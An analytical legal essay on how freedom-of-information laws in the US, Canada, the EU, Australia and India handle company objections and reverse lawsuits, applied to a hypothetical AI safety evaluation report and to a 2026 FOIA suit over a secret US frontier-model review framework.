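An Australian agency must consult a business that may wish to argue that its information is exempt. The agency can still decide to release the information if the business objects, but the business can then seek a review, and the requester receives nothing until the time for review runs out, according to *Personal and business information* (2014), from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). A business that doesn't object loses the right to seek a review and to be told of the decision. Consultation adds 30 days to the agency's deadline, according to OAIC's *Extension to consult a third party*.

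Section 11 of the Government of India's *The Right to Information Act, 2005* (2005) requires an official who intends to release confidential information from or about a third party to notify that party within five days of the request. The third party has ten days to respond, and the official must decide within 40 days of the request. In a decision published on Indian Kanoon, an information commission found that section 11 does not give third parties a veto, reasoning that if they had one, they would not need the appeal that the section provides.

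One clause in section 11 favours companies. It lets officials release information when the public interest outweighs the harm to the third party, "except in the case of trade or commercial secrets protected by law". The Act's main commercial exemption has a public-interest override without that exception, and it isn't obvious how the two provisions fit together.

| Law | Who must be consulted | Time to object | If the company is silent | Wait before release over an objection |
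|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Commerce rule | The direct or indirect source of the information | 7 working days, or 10 | Counts as no objection | 7 working days, or 10 |
| US, Cyber Director's proposal | The direct or indirect source | "Reasonable time" | Counts as no objection | "Reasonable time" |
| Canada | A company whose secrets are in the record, or that release might harm | 20 days | Not consent; the institution decides | 20 days |
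| EU, Commission rules | The document's author | At least 5 working days | Not consent; the Commission decides | 10 working days |
| UK code | Recommended when release is likely to affect someone's interests | None fixed | Not consent; the authority decides | None fixed |
| Australia | A business that may wish to claim an exemption | None fixed; the agency's deadline grows by 30 days | The business loses its right to review | Until the time for review runs out |
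| India | Anyone the confidential information came from or relates to | 10 days | Not consent; the official decides | None fixed; 30 days to appeal |

The Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, a non-profit, reports the period for appeals in India. South Africa's 21-day periods, described earlier, make its process about as slow as Canada's.

### Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products in the United States, follows a much stricter rule than Commerce does. If the public could readily identify a manufacturer from the information, Section 6(b) of the agency's governing Act requires the CPSC to give the manufacturer notice and a summary at least 15 days before disclosure, according to the text on govinfo. The CPSC must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing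 it is fair. A separate provision in the U.S. Code (2017) gives the manufacturer 15 days to mark information as confidential.

Commerce's rule protects commercial information, while section 6(b) covers any information the CPSC obtains under the Act, including reports of injuries. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that section 6(b)'s restrictions also apply to FOIA requests, as Public Citizen's *CPSC Should Be Allowed to Name Deadly Products* explains. A manufacturer can therefore delay release by disputing an accident report's accuracy. That argument doesn't help a company that Commerce consults, because FOIA has no exemption for inaccurate records.

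The best-known example of delay is the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies that Fisher-Price launched in October 2009 and recalled in April 2019. An investigation by the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) found that the company had ignored warnings from pediatricians, parents and foreign regulators and kept marketing the product for overnight sleep. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants Congress to repeal section 6(b), a news report revealed that Fisher-Price and the CPSC had known of at least 19 infant deaths linked to the sleeper.

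Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Jan Schakowsky introduced a repeal bill in 2021, after reports that the exercise company Peloton had obstructed a CPSC investigation. When they reintroduced it in 2023, Blumenthal said the rules gave companies "the right to veto vital CPSC warnings", according to the Consumer Federation of America (2023).

The CPSC can shorten section 6(b)'s 15-day notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. Commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024) wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that section 6(b) "is not a gag order" and that it gives companies due process. They were responding to a maker of weighted infant sleep products that wanted the CPSC to retract safety statements. A commentator in the trade publication Product Safety Letter argued that the CPSC could have warned the public about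 both the Peloton treadmill and the Rock 'n Play without the manufacturers' approval, and blamed the delays on the agency's inefficiency.

Public Citizen accepts part of this. Its testimony to Congress cited a report on earlier dangerous products that blamed delays on the agency's lack of urgency and resources as well as on section 6(b). Fifteen days' notice can't explain years of silence. A more likely explanation is that the duty to check accuracy and the threat of a lawsuit made a small agency more cautious than the law required. Repealing section 6(b) would help, but it wouldn't be enough to make the agency act quickly.

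A similar rule for AI would most hinder disclosure of part A of the example report, the finding that the model crossed a danger threshold. The developer could argue that the testers used unrealistic tools, or that the model had barely crossed the threshold, and officials would have to consider each point while people used the model. In 2008 Congress partly addressed this problem for consumer products. It kept section 6(b) but created a public database in which the CPSC posts safety complaints alongside the manufacturer's comments. An AI regulator could likewise publish a finding with the developer's reply.

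### Who goes unheard

Lawmakers designed consultation to protect people who could lose from disclosure, so nearly everyone an agency consults has a reason to oppose it.

The requester benefits least from consultation. Under the US order, the agency tells the requester that it has consulted the company, but it doesn't have to share what the company wrote. If the developer claims that the prompts in part B are original, a requester who has seen them in a published paper can't point that out. The Canadian Information Commissioner hears from the requester when investigating a complaint, but neither side has a right to see the other's submissions. Commerce warns companies in its rule that FOIA may apply to their objections too, so an American requester can file a separate request for them. They would probably arrive too late to affect the first decision, but they could help in an appeal.

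No law in the table specifically requires officials to consult the people a dangerous model might hurt. The British code comes closest. It advises consulting anyone whose interests a release is likely to affect, which could include people who would benefit from it. When there are too many people to ask individually, it suggests contacting a representative organisation. A department deciding whether to release part A could therefore consult a consumer group or a hospital association.

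Whether an outside evaluator is consulted depends on how the law defines the third party. If METR wrote a report and the developer passed it to CAISI, Commerce's definition would probably cover both METR and the developer, since it includes indirect sources. The European Commission would have to consult METR as the author, and could consult the developer if the circumstances justified it. If METR had sent the report directly to the Commission, the developer would be neither author nor sender, so the rules would not require the Commission to consult it, even about its own model. Developers may want to cover this situation in their contracts with evaluators.

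Employees normally depend on their employer to speak for them, which doesn't work when they disagree with it. An engineer whose warning appears in the example report might want the public to read it. Australia requires agencies to consult people who may wish to object to the release of their personal information, but those people can argue only that release would invade their privacy. The engineer could ask the agency to remove their name but would have no formal way to support release.

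Consultation can also put an employee at risk. Suppose a whistleblower gives CAISI an internal memo and a journalist later requests it. If Commerce treats the company as the memo's indirect source and sends it a copy, the company learns that the government has the memo and may work out who leaked it. Commerce could avoid this by withholding the memo without consulting anyone, but then the journalist would not receive it.

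Whether other companies are entitled to notice varies by country. The customers named in part D did not give the report to the government, so Commerce would have no clear duty to notify them, and they would have to rely on the developer to object. In Canada, they would be entitled to notice if release might harm them. India's rule covers confidential information that "relates to" a third party, which could include a customer or a rival whose model the report uses as a comparison.

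### The example report in Washington and Ottawa

Suppose a journalist asks CAISI for the example report on a Monday, 60 days before the model's launch, and someone makes the same request to a Canadian institution that has a copy. Both decide to release part A and withhold the rest, and both developers object. The timings in the table are for a case with no public holidays, where the US letters take a few days and Canada uses all the time the law allows.

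| Step | CAISI | Canadian institution |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer receives notice | Day 10 | Day 30 |
| Objection due | Day 24, with an extension | Day 50 |
| Agency decides | Day 28 | Day 60 |
| Developer learns of the decision | Day 31 | Day 60 |
| Requester gets part A | Day 45 | Day 80 |

The American journalist would have the finding about two weeks before launch. The Canadian journalist would have it 20 days after launch, when people would already be using the model and the developer might have published the same finding in its system card. Most of the Canadian delay arises because the institution has up to 30 days to send its first notice. If it sent the notice on day 5 and decided as soon as the developer's 20 days were up, it could also release part A on day 45. A lawsuit by the developer could add months or years to either timetable.

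The American schedule is optimistic because Commerce would have to find the report, consult the developer and decide within 20 working days. If the developer didn't reply, the schedule would be shorter, because Commerce would treat the silence as no objection and could release part A on day 28 without a second notice. In Canada, a developer that ignored the first notice would still receive the decision and have 20 days to go to court, so the journalist would still wait until day 80.

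## Lawsuits by companies to stop disclosure

A company that has objected to a release and lost can ask a court to block the release. US lawyers call this a reverse FOIA suit. The company sues the agency that plans to release its information, and the requester does not automatically take part.

### *Chrysler v. Brown* and the Trade Secrets Act

The American rules come from a dispute over records about Chrysler's workforce. Federal contractors had to report to the government whom they employed and how they planned to provide equal opportunity. In May 1975 a Defense Department agency told Chrysler that outsiders had requested the equal-opportunity plan for its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware, and a government report on an investigation there. Chrysler objected, but the agency decided to release both documents, and Chrysler sued on the planned release date.

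In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that FOIA gave Chrysler no right to block the release. FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to, so they protect a company's secrets only if the agency chooses to use them. Chrysler also relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for federal employees to reveal trade secrets, confidential statistics and similar business information unless authorised by law. The Court held that companies can't sue under that law either.

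Companies can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people harmed by a federal agency's decision ask a court to set it aside if it is unlawful or arbitrary. A release that breaches the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, is unlawful, so a company can rely on that law indirectly in such a suit.

The government argued that the Labor Department's disclosure regulations authorised the release. The Court disagreed, because a regulation can authorise disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it and the agency followed the required steps, including public notice and comment. An internal policy would not be enough to let the Commerce Department publish findings like part A of the example report over a developer's objection, and Commerce would probably need a new power from Congress.

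The D.C. Circuit held in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987) that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 covers. An agency therefore normally can't choose to release a company's confidential commercial information, although it can choose to release its staff's internal discussions despite Exemption 5. Most reverse FOIA suits depend on Exemption 4 for this reason.

### What the court reviews

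The judge normally looks only at the file the agency had when it decided and asks whether the decision was reasonable. The company has to prove that the information must stay secret. According to the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, courts have refused to read sworn statements that a company had not first given to the agency. If the company and the agency make equally plausible predictions about the effect of disclosure, the agency wins. A judge decides the question from scratch only when the agency's procedures were inadequate.

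In a requester's lawsuit, by contrast, the agency must prove its case to a judge who decides afresh. A developer that plans to sue must therefore prepare its evidence much earlier than a requester. The few days that Commerce allows for objections may be the developer's only chance to submit the evidence its lawsuit would depend on.

Companies still win some of these cases. An agency that justifies release by saying the information is already public has to prove that for the particular document. To release part A on that ground, CAISI would have to show that the system card disclosed the same finding. In 1992 a judge ruled for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas after NASA rejected the company's evidence without collecting any of its own. Three years later NASA asked for a chance to reconsider, and the court replied that a poor decision did not entitle the agency to a second chance.

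A company cannot sue until the agency has made a final decision to release the records, and the case ends if the requester withdraws the request. A company also cannot use a reverse suit to avoid a ruling that a requester has already won. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit rejected such an attempt by the software company Synopsys because another court had already ordered the release of its employment data. A company that learns of a requester's lawsuit should therefore join it.

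### How *Argus Leader* changed the odds

Under *Argus Leader*, courts no longer ask whether disclosure would cause competitive harm, a prediction on which judges often deferred to the agency. They ask how the company treats its own information, and the company has the best evidence of that. In *Ryan v. Department of the Interior* (2022), the Fifth Circuit sent a dispute back because the agency had not fully considered the new test.

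The foreseeable-harm condition may reduce this advantage, but it doesn't apply where another law prohibits disclosure. This makes its relationship to the Trade Secrets Act circular. Companies say that the Act is such a law, so they need not show harm. Requesters can answer that the Act doesn't apply, because FOIA requires the release of harmless information and so authorises it. The requesters' reading seems better, because the companies' reading would leave the condition with almost no effect on business records. The Ninth Circuit avoided the question in the workforce-data case. *Narrowing FOIA’s Exemption for Business Secrets*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that *Argus Leader* helped firms hide damaging information but that two later appeals rulings could limit its effect.

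The question came up in a case about Sunoco's Mariner East 2 pipeline, which carries propane and butane through Pennsylvania. In 2019 the federal pipeline regulator accused Sunoco of several violations, including failing to tailor its public safety messages to what a rupture of this pipeline could do. The regulator's notice quoted Sunoco's own modelling. According to PA Environment Daily's *Pipeline & Hazardous Materials Safety Administration Told A Federal Court Sunoco Cannot* (2021), the passages Sunoco wanted to hide gave the greatest distance at which people would feel heat from an explosion and the greatest predicted extent of a spill. These figures closely match part A because they describe how far a dangerous product could hurt people outside the company.

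The regulator consulted Sunoco, rejected its objections and prepared to give the full notice to requesters. Sunoco sued, and the regulator agreed to hold the notice back until the court decided. Sunoco argued that the figures were confidential commercial information and also fell under Exemption 7(F), which protects law enforcement information that could endanger someone. The regulator replied that the figures were general and did not identify any vulnerable point on the line.

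In September 2023 the court rejected Sunoco's safety argument because an agency may release information that Exemption 7(F) covers (Department of Transportation, *DOT Litigation News*, 2023). It let the commercial argument go forward. The regulator then took its decision back to reconsider, partly because it had never asked whether release would cause foreseeable harm. The parties were still filing status reports in July 2024, three years after Sunoco sued (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, docket for *Sunoco Pipeline, L.P. v. U.S. Department of Transportation*, 2021).

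Because of the ruling on Exemption 7(F), a developer could not stop CAISI from publishing a working method of attacking the unfixed weakness (part C) merely by proving that publication would be dangerous. The developer would have to show that the weakness was confidential commercial information, or find another law that forbids release, such as the 2015 law on cyber-threat information.

### The standard in 2026

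In June 2026, Judge Friedrich, who decided the *Greenspan* case on Tesla's records, applied the current standard in a case about privacy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had sued for recordings and transcripts of conversations between Joe Biden and his biographer, which a special counsel had used in an investigation. The Justice Department first withheld them, then decided to release them. It offered to hold off until June 15 if Biden joined the case promptly, according to an earlier opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026). Biden joined and asked the judge to block the release.

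Friedrich refused, according to the Department of Justice's *Heritage Found. v. DOJ* (2026). She accepted that Biden could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the Privacy Act limits what the department may disclose. But the department had admitted that it was changing its position, given reasons and removed the passages about his family. She read the material herself and found the decision reasonable. Biden also argued that the department had acted out of political hostility, but she held that a court can't reject an agency's stated reasons just because the agency might have had others.

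An agency could similarly change its mind about a developer's records if a new administration disliked the developer. Proof of hostility alone would probably not stop the release. The developer would still be in a better position than Biden, because the privacy exemptions in his case let the department weigh the public interest, which Friedrich found unusually strong. Exemption 4 does not involve that weighing, so CAISI could not justify releasing a confidential part A by arguing that the public needed to know.

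### *Waymo v. California DMV*

State courts hear similar suits under state law, including one about the safety of driverless cars. In early 2021 Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy its driverless cars on public streets. It marked the application and its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions as confidential business information. The DMV granted the permit that year.

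On about October 18, 2021, the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the application under the California Public Records Act. The DMV invited Waymo to black out its trade secrets, then sent the requester the censored version. According to GovTech's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, a reprinted *Los Angeles Times* report, the blacked-out parts included some of the DMV's own questions. The topics Waymo wanted to hide included:

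- how it would handle emergencies involving its driverless cars;
- what it would do if a car drove somewhere it was not supposed to go;
- the limits on the cars' ability to handle San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills;
- descriptions of crashes.

The requester challenged some of the redactions, and the DMV passed the challenge on to Waymo on January 3, 2022. Waymo agreed on January 20 to release a little more. The DMV then said it would have to release everything unredacted unless Waymo got a court order. Waymo sued the next day.

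A judge temporarily blocked the release on January 31 and ordered the DMV to explain why the block should not continue. On February 14 the DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose a longer injunction. The requester, whose name never became public in the case, did not appear. In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), Judge Shelleyanne Chang of Sacramento County Superior Court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court decides the whole case. She called Waymo's chance of winning "very high" and found that release could do Waymo great harm, while nobody had shown that waiting would harm the DMV or the requester.

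Waymo relied on the trade secret privilege in section 1060 of California's Evidence Code, which lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, and stop others from disclosing it, if this "will not tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The state's Public Records Act exempts anything the privilege protects. The exception for fraud and injustice is the closest the privilege comes to a public-interest override, and safety information is an obvious case for it. If the withheld pages showed that Waymo knew of a danger it had denied in public, the privilege should not have applied.

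Chang wrote that she had no evidence of fraud or injustice before her. She was unlikely to have any, because the requester could not see the passages and was not in court, the DMV had read them but chose not to argue, and Waymo had no reason to look for evidence against itself. California's courts also place much of the burden on the opponent of the privilege. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), where the injured side wanted a tyre maker's rubber formulas, an appeals court held that once a company shows it has a trade secret, the other side must explain specifically why it needs the information to prove its case. It is less clear how this rule applies to a member of the public requesting a record, who usually has no case to prove.

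Nobody contested Waymo's evidence in Sacramento. An opponent could have asked why descriptions of crashes were trade secrets when the DMV already published reports of collisions involving self-driving cars under test. An opponent could also have argued that the limits on tunnels and hills were the same kind of data as the "operational design domain" fields in the *Washington Post*'s lawsuit, where the regulator, with Tesla on its side, failed to show harm. The *Post* case arose under a different law, and the ruling for Waymo was preliminary, but the *Post* case also differed because the newspaper was there to contest the evidence. The Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) also describes the requester's absence as a key factor.

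### Europe and Canada

European companies can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision to release their documents. Filing the suit doesn't stop the release, so the company must also ask for a suspension and show that it faces serious and irreparable harm. In the *PTC Therapeutics* case, the European Medicines Agency decided to release a PTC trial report in November 2015. PTC won a suspension in 2016, lost on the merits in 2018 and lost its appeal in January 2020, so the suit kept the report secret for about four years.

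The Court of Justice decided *MSD Animal Health Innovation v European Medicines Agency* on the same day. MSD wanted to stop the release of toxicology studies on a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both companies argued that the agency should have presumed such reports entirely confidential. Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court, had agreed with them. The Court held that an institution may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality or examine each document instead. It also expected companies to raise specific objections with the agency before the decision. If the European Commission wanted to release part A, the developer could not object merely because the report belonged to a confidential class.

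In Canada, the company applies to the Federal Court under section 44 of the Access to Information Act. The judge decides anew whether an exemption applies, without the deference that American judges give agencies, but the company must prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

In *Merck Frosst Canada Ltd. v. Canada (Health)* (2012), Merck tried to stop Health Canada from releasing parts of its application to sell Singulair, an asthma drug. After about a decade of litigation, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against Merck by six votes to three. The majority treated trade secrets as a narrow class of technical information. It also held that a company claiming commercial harm must show a reasonable expectation of probable harm, which is well above a mere possibility but can be less than an even chance. Merck's predictions of harm were too general to meet that standard. A developer trying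 to block release of part A would need to explain how a rival could use the finding.

Under the Canadian Act, when a company applies to the court, the institution must tell the requester, who may join the case as a party. This safeguard might have changed the result in Sacramento.

### Who gains from a lawsuit

A company can benefit from a suit even if it loses, because the record usually stays secret while the case is pending. Sunoco paid a $402 filing fee, and lawyers cost far more, but the total would be small for a developer with a large launch ahead. In the Washington example, the journalist would get part A 15 days before launch, so the developer would need to delay disclosure by only 15 days to keep part A secret until launch. A temporary order followed by a hearing could easily take that long, as it did for Waymo.

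Agencies have little reason to fight these lawsuits. They have to pay staff and lawyers to defend a release that mostly benefits others, and a mistaken release could, in theory, expose an official to prosecution. The Waymo report noted that the DMV in effect left the court to decide what counted as a trade secret. Leaving that decision to a court is defensible when officials can't judge a technical claim themselves, but it works only if someone argues for disclosure.

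An agency's failure to contest a finding can decide a federal case too. In 1999 the Fifth Circuit barred a department from releasing documents that a plant's owner had supplied during an investigation. The lower court had found that Exemption 4 covered the documents, and because the department didn't contest that finding, the Trade Secrets Act applied.

A requester may hear of the suit too late, or not at all. The Justice Department's own FOIA regulation requires its offices to tell the requester when a company sues, but *Chrysler* imposes no such duty. Requesters can ask to join the suit. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit let one join as of right because the requester and the EPA disagreed about pausing the case, which meant the agency was not adequately representing the requester. But joining takes a lawyer, and FOIA makes only the government pay a successful requester's legal fees, so a journalist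 who defeats a company in federal court will normally have to pay their own. In California, however, an appeals court held in 2018 that the *Los Angeles Times* could recover fees from a police union that had sued to keep a report secret.

A requester who does not join the company's suit can also lose the chance to get the records by suing later. In *GTE Sylvania v. Consumers Union* (1980), consumer groups had requested reports of accidents with television sets. The manufacturers won an order blocking the reports' release in a case that did not include the groups. When the groups sued under FOIA, the Supreme Court held that an agency obeying a court order is not "improperly" withholding records, so FOIA gave them no remedy. A requester who learns that a developer has sued over the example report is therefore safer asking to join before the judge rules than planning to sue separately afterwards.

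A requester who has already sued is better placed to oppose a company's lawsuit. Environmental groups took the EPA to court for allegedly withholding health and safety information about chemicals. In March 2026, after the agency sent the chemical maker Arkema two notices, Arkema sued to stop it from releasing information the groups wanted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkema Asks Court to Bar EPA From Releasing Its Trade Secrets* (2026). Those groups already have lawyers and know what they want the records for, so Arkema is much less likely than Waymo to face no opposition in court.

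### The case for letting companies sue

The strongest argument for reverse suits is that publication is permanent. A court can later order an agency to release a record it wrongly withheld, but if the agency wrongly publishes a customer list, no order can take that knowledge back from rivals. Without a lawsuit, a hurried official could disclose work that took a company years.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Proposed Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of* (2021), written in support of Sunoco, lists cases that agencies lost after deciding to release company information. In *United Technologies v. Department of Defense* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected the department's "naked conclusion" that releasing technical information would not help competitors. In a 2008 case, the Air Force justified a release by claiming that it had disclosed similar information before, but had no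 evidence for this. The Chamber also argues that companies will volunteer less information if they cannot stop an unlawful release, and that hostile actors could use pipeline modelling to plan an attack.

These arguments are convincing for parts B and D of the example report, where release could help a rival. The security argument is strong for part C, although the Sunoco ruling shows that a reverse suit is a poor way to make it. The arguments are weaker for part A. The Chamber says that safety information can be commercial, and the court in Sunoco's case accepted that this was at least plausible, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sunoco Pipeline, L.P. v. DOT* (2021). But releasing a commercial finding may do little damage. Waymo claimed more broadly that releasing its safety information would have a "chilling effect" on investment in driverless cars. The court did not test that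 claim, and driverless-car companies have strong reasons to enter the California market regardless.

### Proposed changes

Some proposals would change what a company has to prove. In July 2019, a month after *Argus Leader*, Senators Grassley, Leahy, Cornyn and Feinstein introduced a bill to restore the older test of substantial competitive harm. Congress did not pass it, but courts could partly do the same without a new law by applying the foreseeable-harm condition to companies' suits. A developer would then have to explain how release would hurt its business, even if nobody disputed that it kept the report private.

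Changing the test would not have helped in Sacramento, because nobody was there to argue against Waymo. Texas addresses this problem by requiring anyone who sues to keep a record secret to show the court that they made a timely, good-faith effort to tell the requester about the suit and the right to join it. The law also forbids suing the requester. The defendant is normally the state attorney general, who rules on disputed requests and therefore has a ruling to defend.

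A court in Washington State may block release only if it finds that disclosure would clearly not be in the public interest and would cause substantial and irreparable damage. If that test had applied in Sacramento, Chang would have had to consider the public's interest in how driverless cars handle emergencies. She would still have heard only from Waymo's lawyers, so Washington's test would work best alongside a duty to notify the requester, like the one in Texas.

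Neither change would stop a developer from using a weak suit to delay disclosure past a launch date. To prevent this, courts would need to hear these cases quickly and allow the immediate release of the undisputed parts of a record. A judge who blocked parts B to D of the example report could still allow the release of part A while the parties argued about the rest.

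## The request for the United States pre-release review framework

The leading American lawsuit over AI secrecy concerns the government's own rules, not a developer's safety report. In *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, the non-profit Protect Democracy is seeking the framework under which federal officials review advanced models before release, and the names of the organisations that get early access to them. The government has refused, citing four FOIA exemptions.

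### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease et al., 2026) recounts that the White House had pulled an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology executives had already assembled for the signing. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed disclaims any power to license models. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from the 90 officials had considered, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

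Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that section 3 of the order calls for a classified process for testing models but does not call for the voluntary framework with developers to be classified. Section 3(a) gave agencies 60 days to create the process, which tests whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Section 3(b) gave them the same 60 days to agree the framework with developers. The framework was to cover how a developer finds out whether its model is covered, how the government gets early access, and how "trusted partners" get the model before everyone else.

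Officials were choosing partners before they had finished the framework. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide. One of them, Mythos 5, became available again first to unnamed trusted partners, and the bureau lifted all the controls on June 30. In late June, according to the complaint, OpenAI privately agreed to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

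In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Anyone can still request a finished but unpublished assessment under FOIA, and CAISI would have to find a legal ground for refusing, because the instruction isn't an exemption.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and a White House official said it was complete by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials met technology companies on August 4 to go over the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, leaves out open models, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

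Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). The White House has also argued that some tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. Some in the industry complained that companies that officials had not briefed might decline to volunteer because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

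### From the request to the October refusal

Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to four agencies on August 7: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and Commerce's export-control bureau. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records. Three cover the review framework: its full text, the companies taking part or invited to take part, and the legal authority for it. The other three cover the terms of participation, the companies and the legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under the same order.

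The group asked for faster handling, and most of its public-interest argument supported that request. FOIA has no general public-interest override, so this is the main use for such an argument, apart from fee waivers. A requester who proves that the public urgently needs a record gets an earlier decision, but the same exemptions apply.

The Cyber Director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal to speed up the request and appealed the next day. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not answer within the ten days the Act allows, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to deliver the request another way.

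On September 1 Protect Democracy sued all four agencies and asked for a preliminary injunction. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would require the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to release the records, with a Vaughn index of anything withheld, by September 30. The *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Protect Democracy, 2026) gives three reasons for the urgency. Congress was about to decide whether to renew the 2015 cyber-sharing law, on which GOLD EAGLE relies. New models were going through the review every few weeks, so information about it would soon be out of date. State legislators, investors and independent evaluators were also making decisions without knowing the federal rules.

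More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then urged the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, is addressed to Trump.

The science office quickly released the first records, 132 pages with nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), an AI researcher and critic who received a copy from Protect Democracy, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that he learned little beyond the names of two officials in the discussion: Michael Kratsios, who runs the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer.

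According to Bot Mutiny, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories in a joint status report filed on September 15: the framework's text, the legal authority for both programs, records given to AI companies that disclose the terms of joining GOLD EAGLE, and documents identifying the trusted partners. It dropped its broader requests for every company taking part in either program.

The Cyber Director's office answered for all four agencies on October 30 and withheld everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the September agreement. That may be a little harsh, because an agency that agrees to narrow a request normally promises to search for and process records but keeps its exemptions.

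### What the government withheld

| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal and privileged material) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners: emails and one Commerce letter | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (commercial information) |

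The government's strongest case for withholding is the draft order. It dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version, and it includes discussion between the Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Exemption 5 exists largely to protect drafts and legal advice. But the government also cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If officials have no later document stating that authority, its absence is useful for Protect Democracy to know, even without seeing the draft.

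None of the 30 records appears to contain GOLD EAGLE's participation terms. Protect Democracy could challenge the search, since the White House said in July that the clearinghouse was already taking in vulnerabilities, and companies had presumably agreed to some terms by then. The terms could also be with an agency that the group didn't ask. According to its request letter, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon helped launch GOLD EAGLE, and neither is a defendant.

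The earliest partner message predates the finished framework by more than a month, so officials were clearing partners under earlier arrangements, perhaps those they had made with Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims when it published its account on November 6. Protect Democracy's September brief doesn't address those claims because the group filed it before any agency had claimed an exemption.

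### Whether officials can classify the framework late

Exemption 1 protects only properly classified records, and Protect Democracy has some evidence that the framework was not classified when officials finished it. The order provides for secrecy only in the benchmarking process, and officials went over the framework with private companies. On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the government would not necessarily broadcast something just because it was unclassified. Protect Democracy took this as an admission that the framework was unclassified. The remark falls short of an admission because the official was anonymous and spoke of "things" in general, but it is hard to see why anyone would have said it about a classified document.

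Even a clear admission would not settle the matter, because President Obama's 2009 order on classified information lets officials classify a record after someone has requested it under FOIA, as long as the government has not already officially released the information to the public. They must decide document by document, and the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official must take part in or direct each decision. Showing a document to a few companies in private is probably not a public release.

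Protect Democracy should therefore ask who classified the framework and when. If officials classified it before August 7, the White House remark was a mistake or referred to something else. If they classified it afterwards, the government has to prove that it followed the special procedure, and a judge might reasonably ask what had changed.

The government also has to explain the danger. According to Bot Mutiny, the government claimed in its letter that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The 2009 order uses "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage" for its three levels of classification, so the phrase doesn't reveal which level officials chose. According to Axios, the framework was supposed to set out requirements for cybersecurity, insider threats and the handling of models, and details of how the government protects its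 copy of a model could help a spy steal it. Judges usually defer to officials on such risks.

Exemption 1 fits the partner messages less naturally, because officials sent them to private companies. Government rules forbid sending classified information over ordinary email, so officials either used a secure channel or did not regard the names as classified at the time. In the second case, the government's best argument is that the names are more sensitive together than separately. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that itself qualifies for classification. A complete list of the organisations holding an unreleased model that is good at hacking would help a foreign intelligence service choose its targets. This argument is fairly good, but it is stronger for the whole list than for any one name.

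### Whether the framework is an internal document

The government's other main ground for withholding the framework is Exemption 5. According to Bot Mutiny, it cites the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and attorney-client advice.

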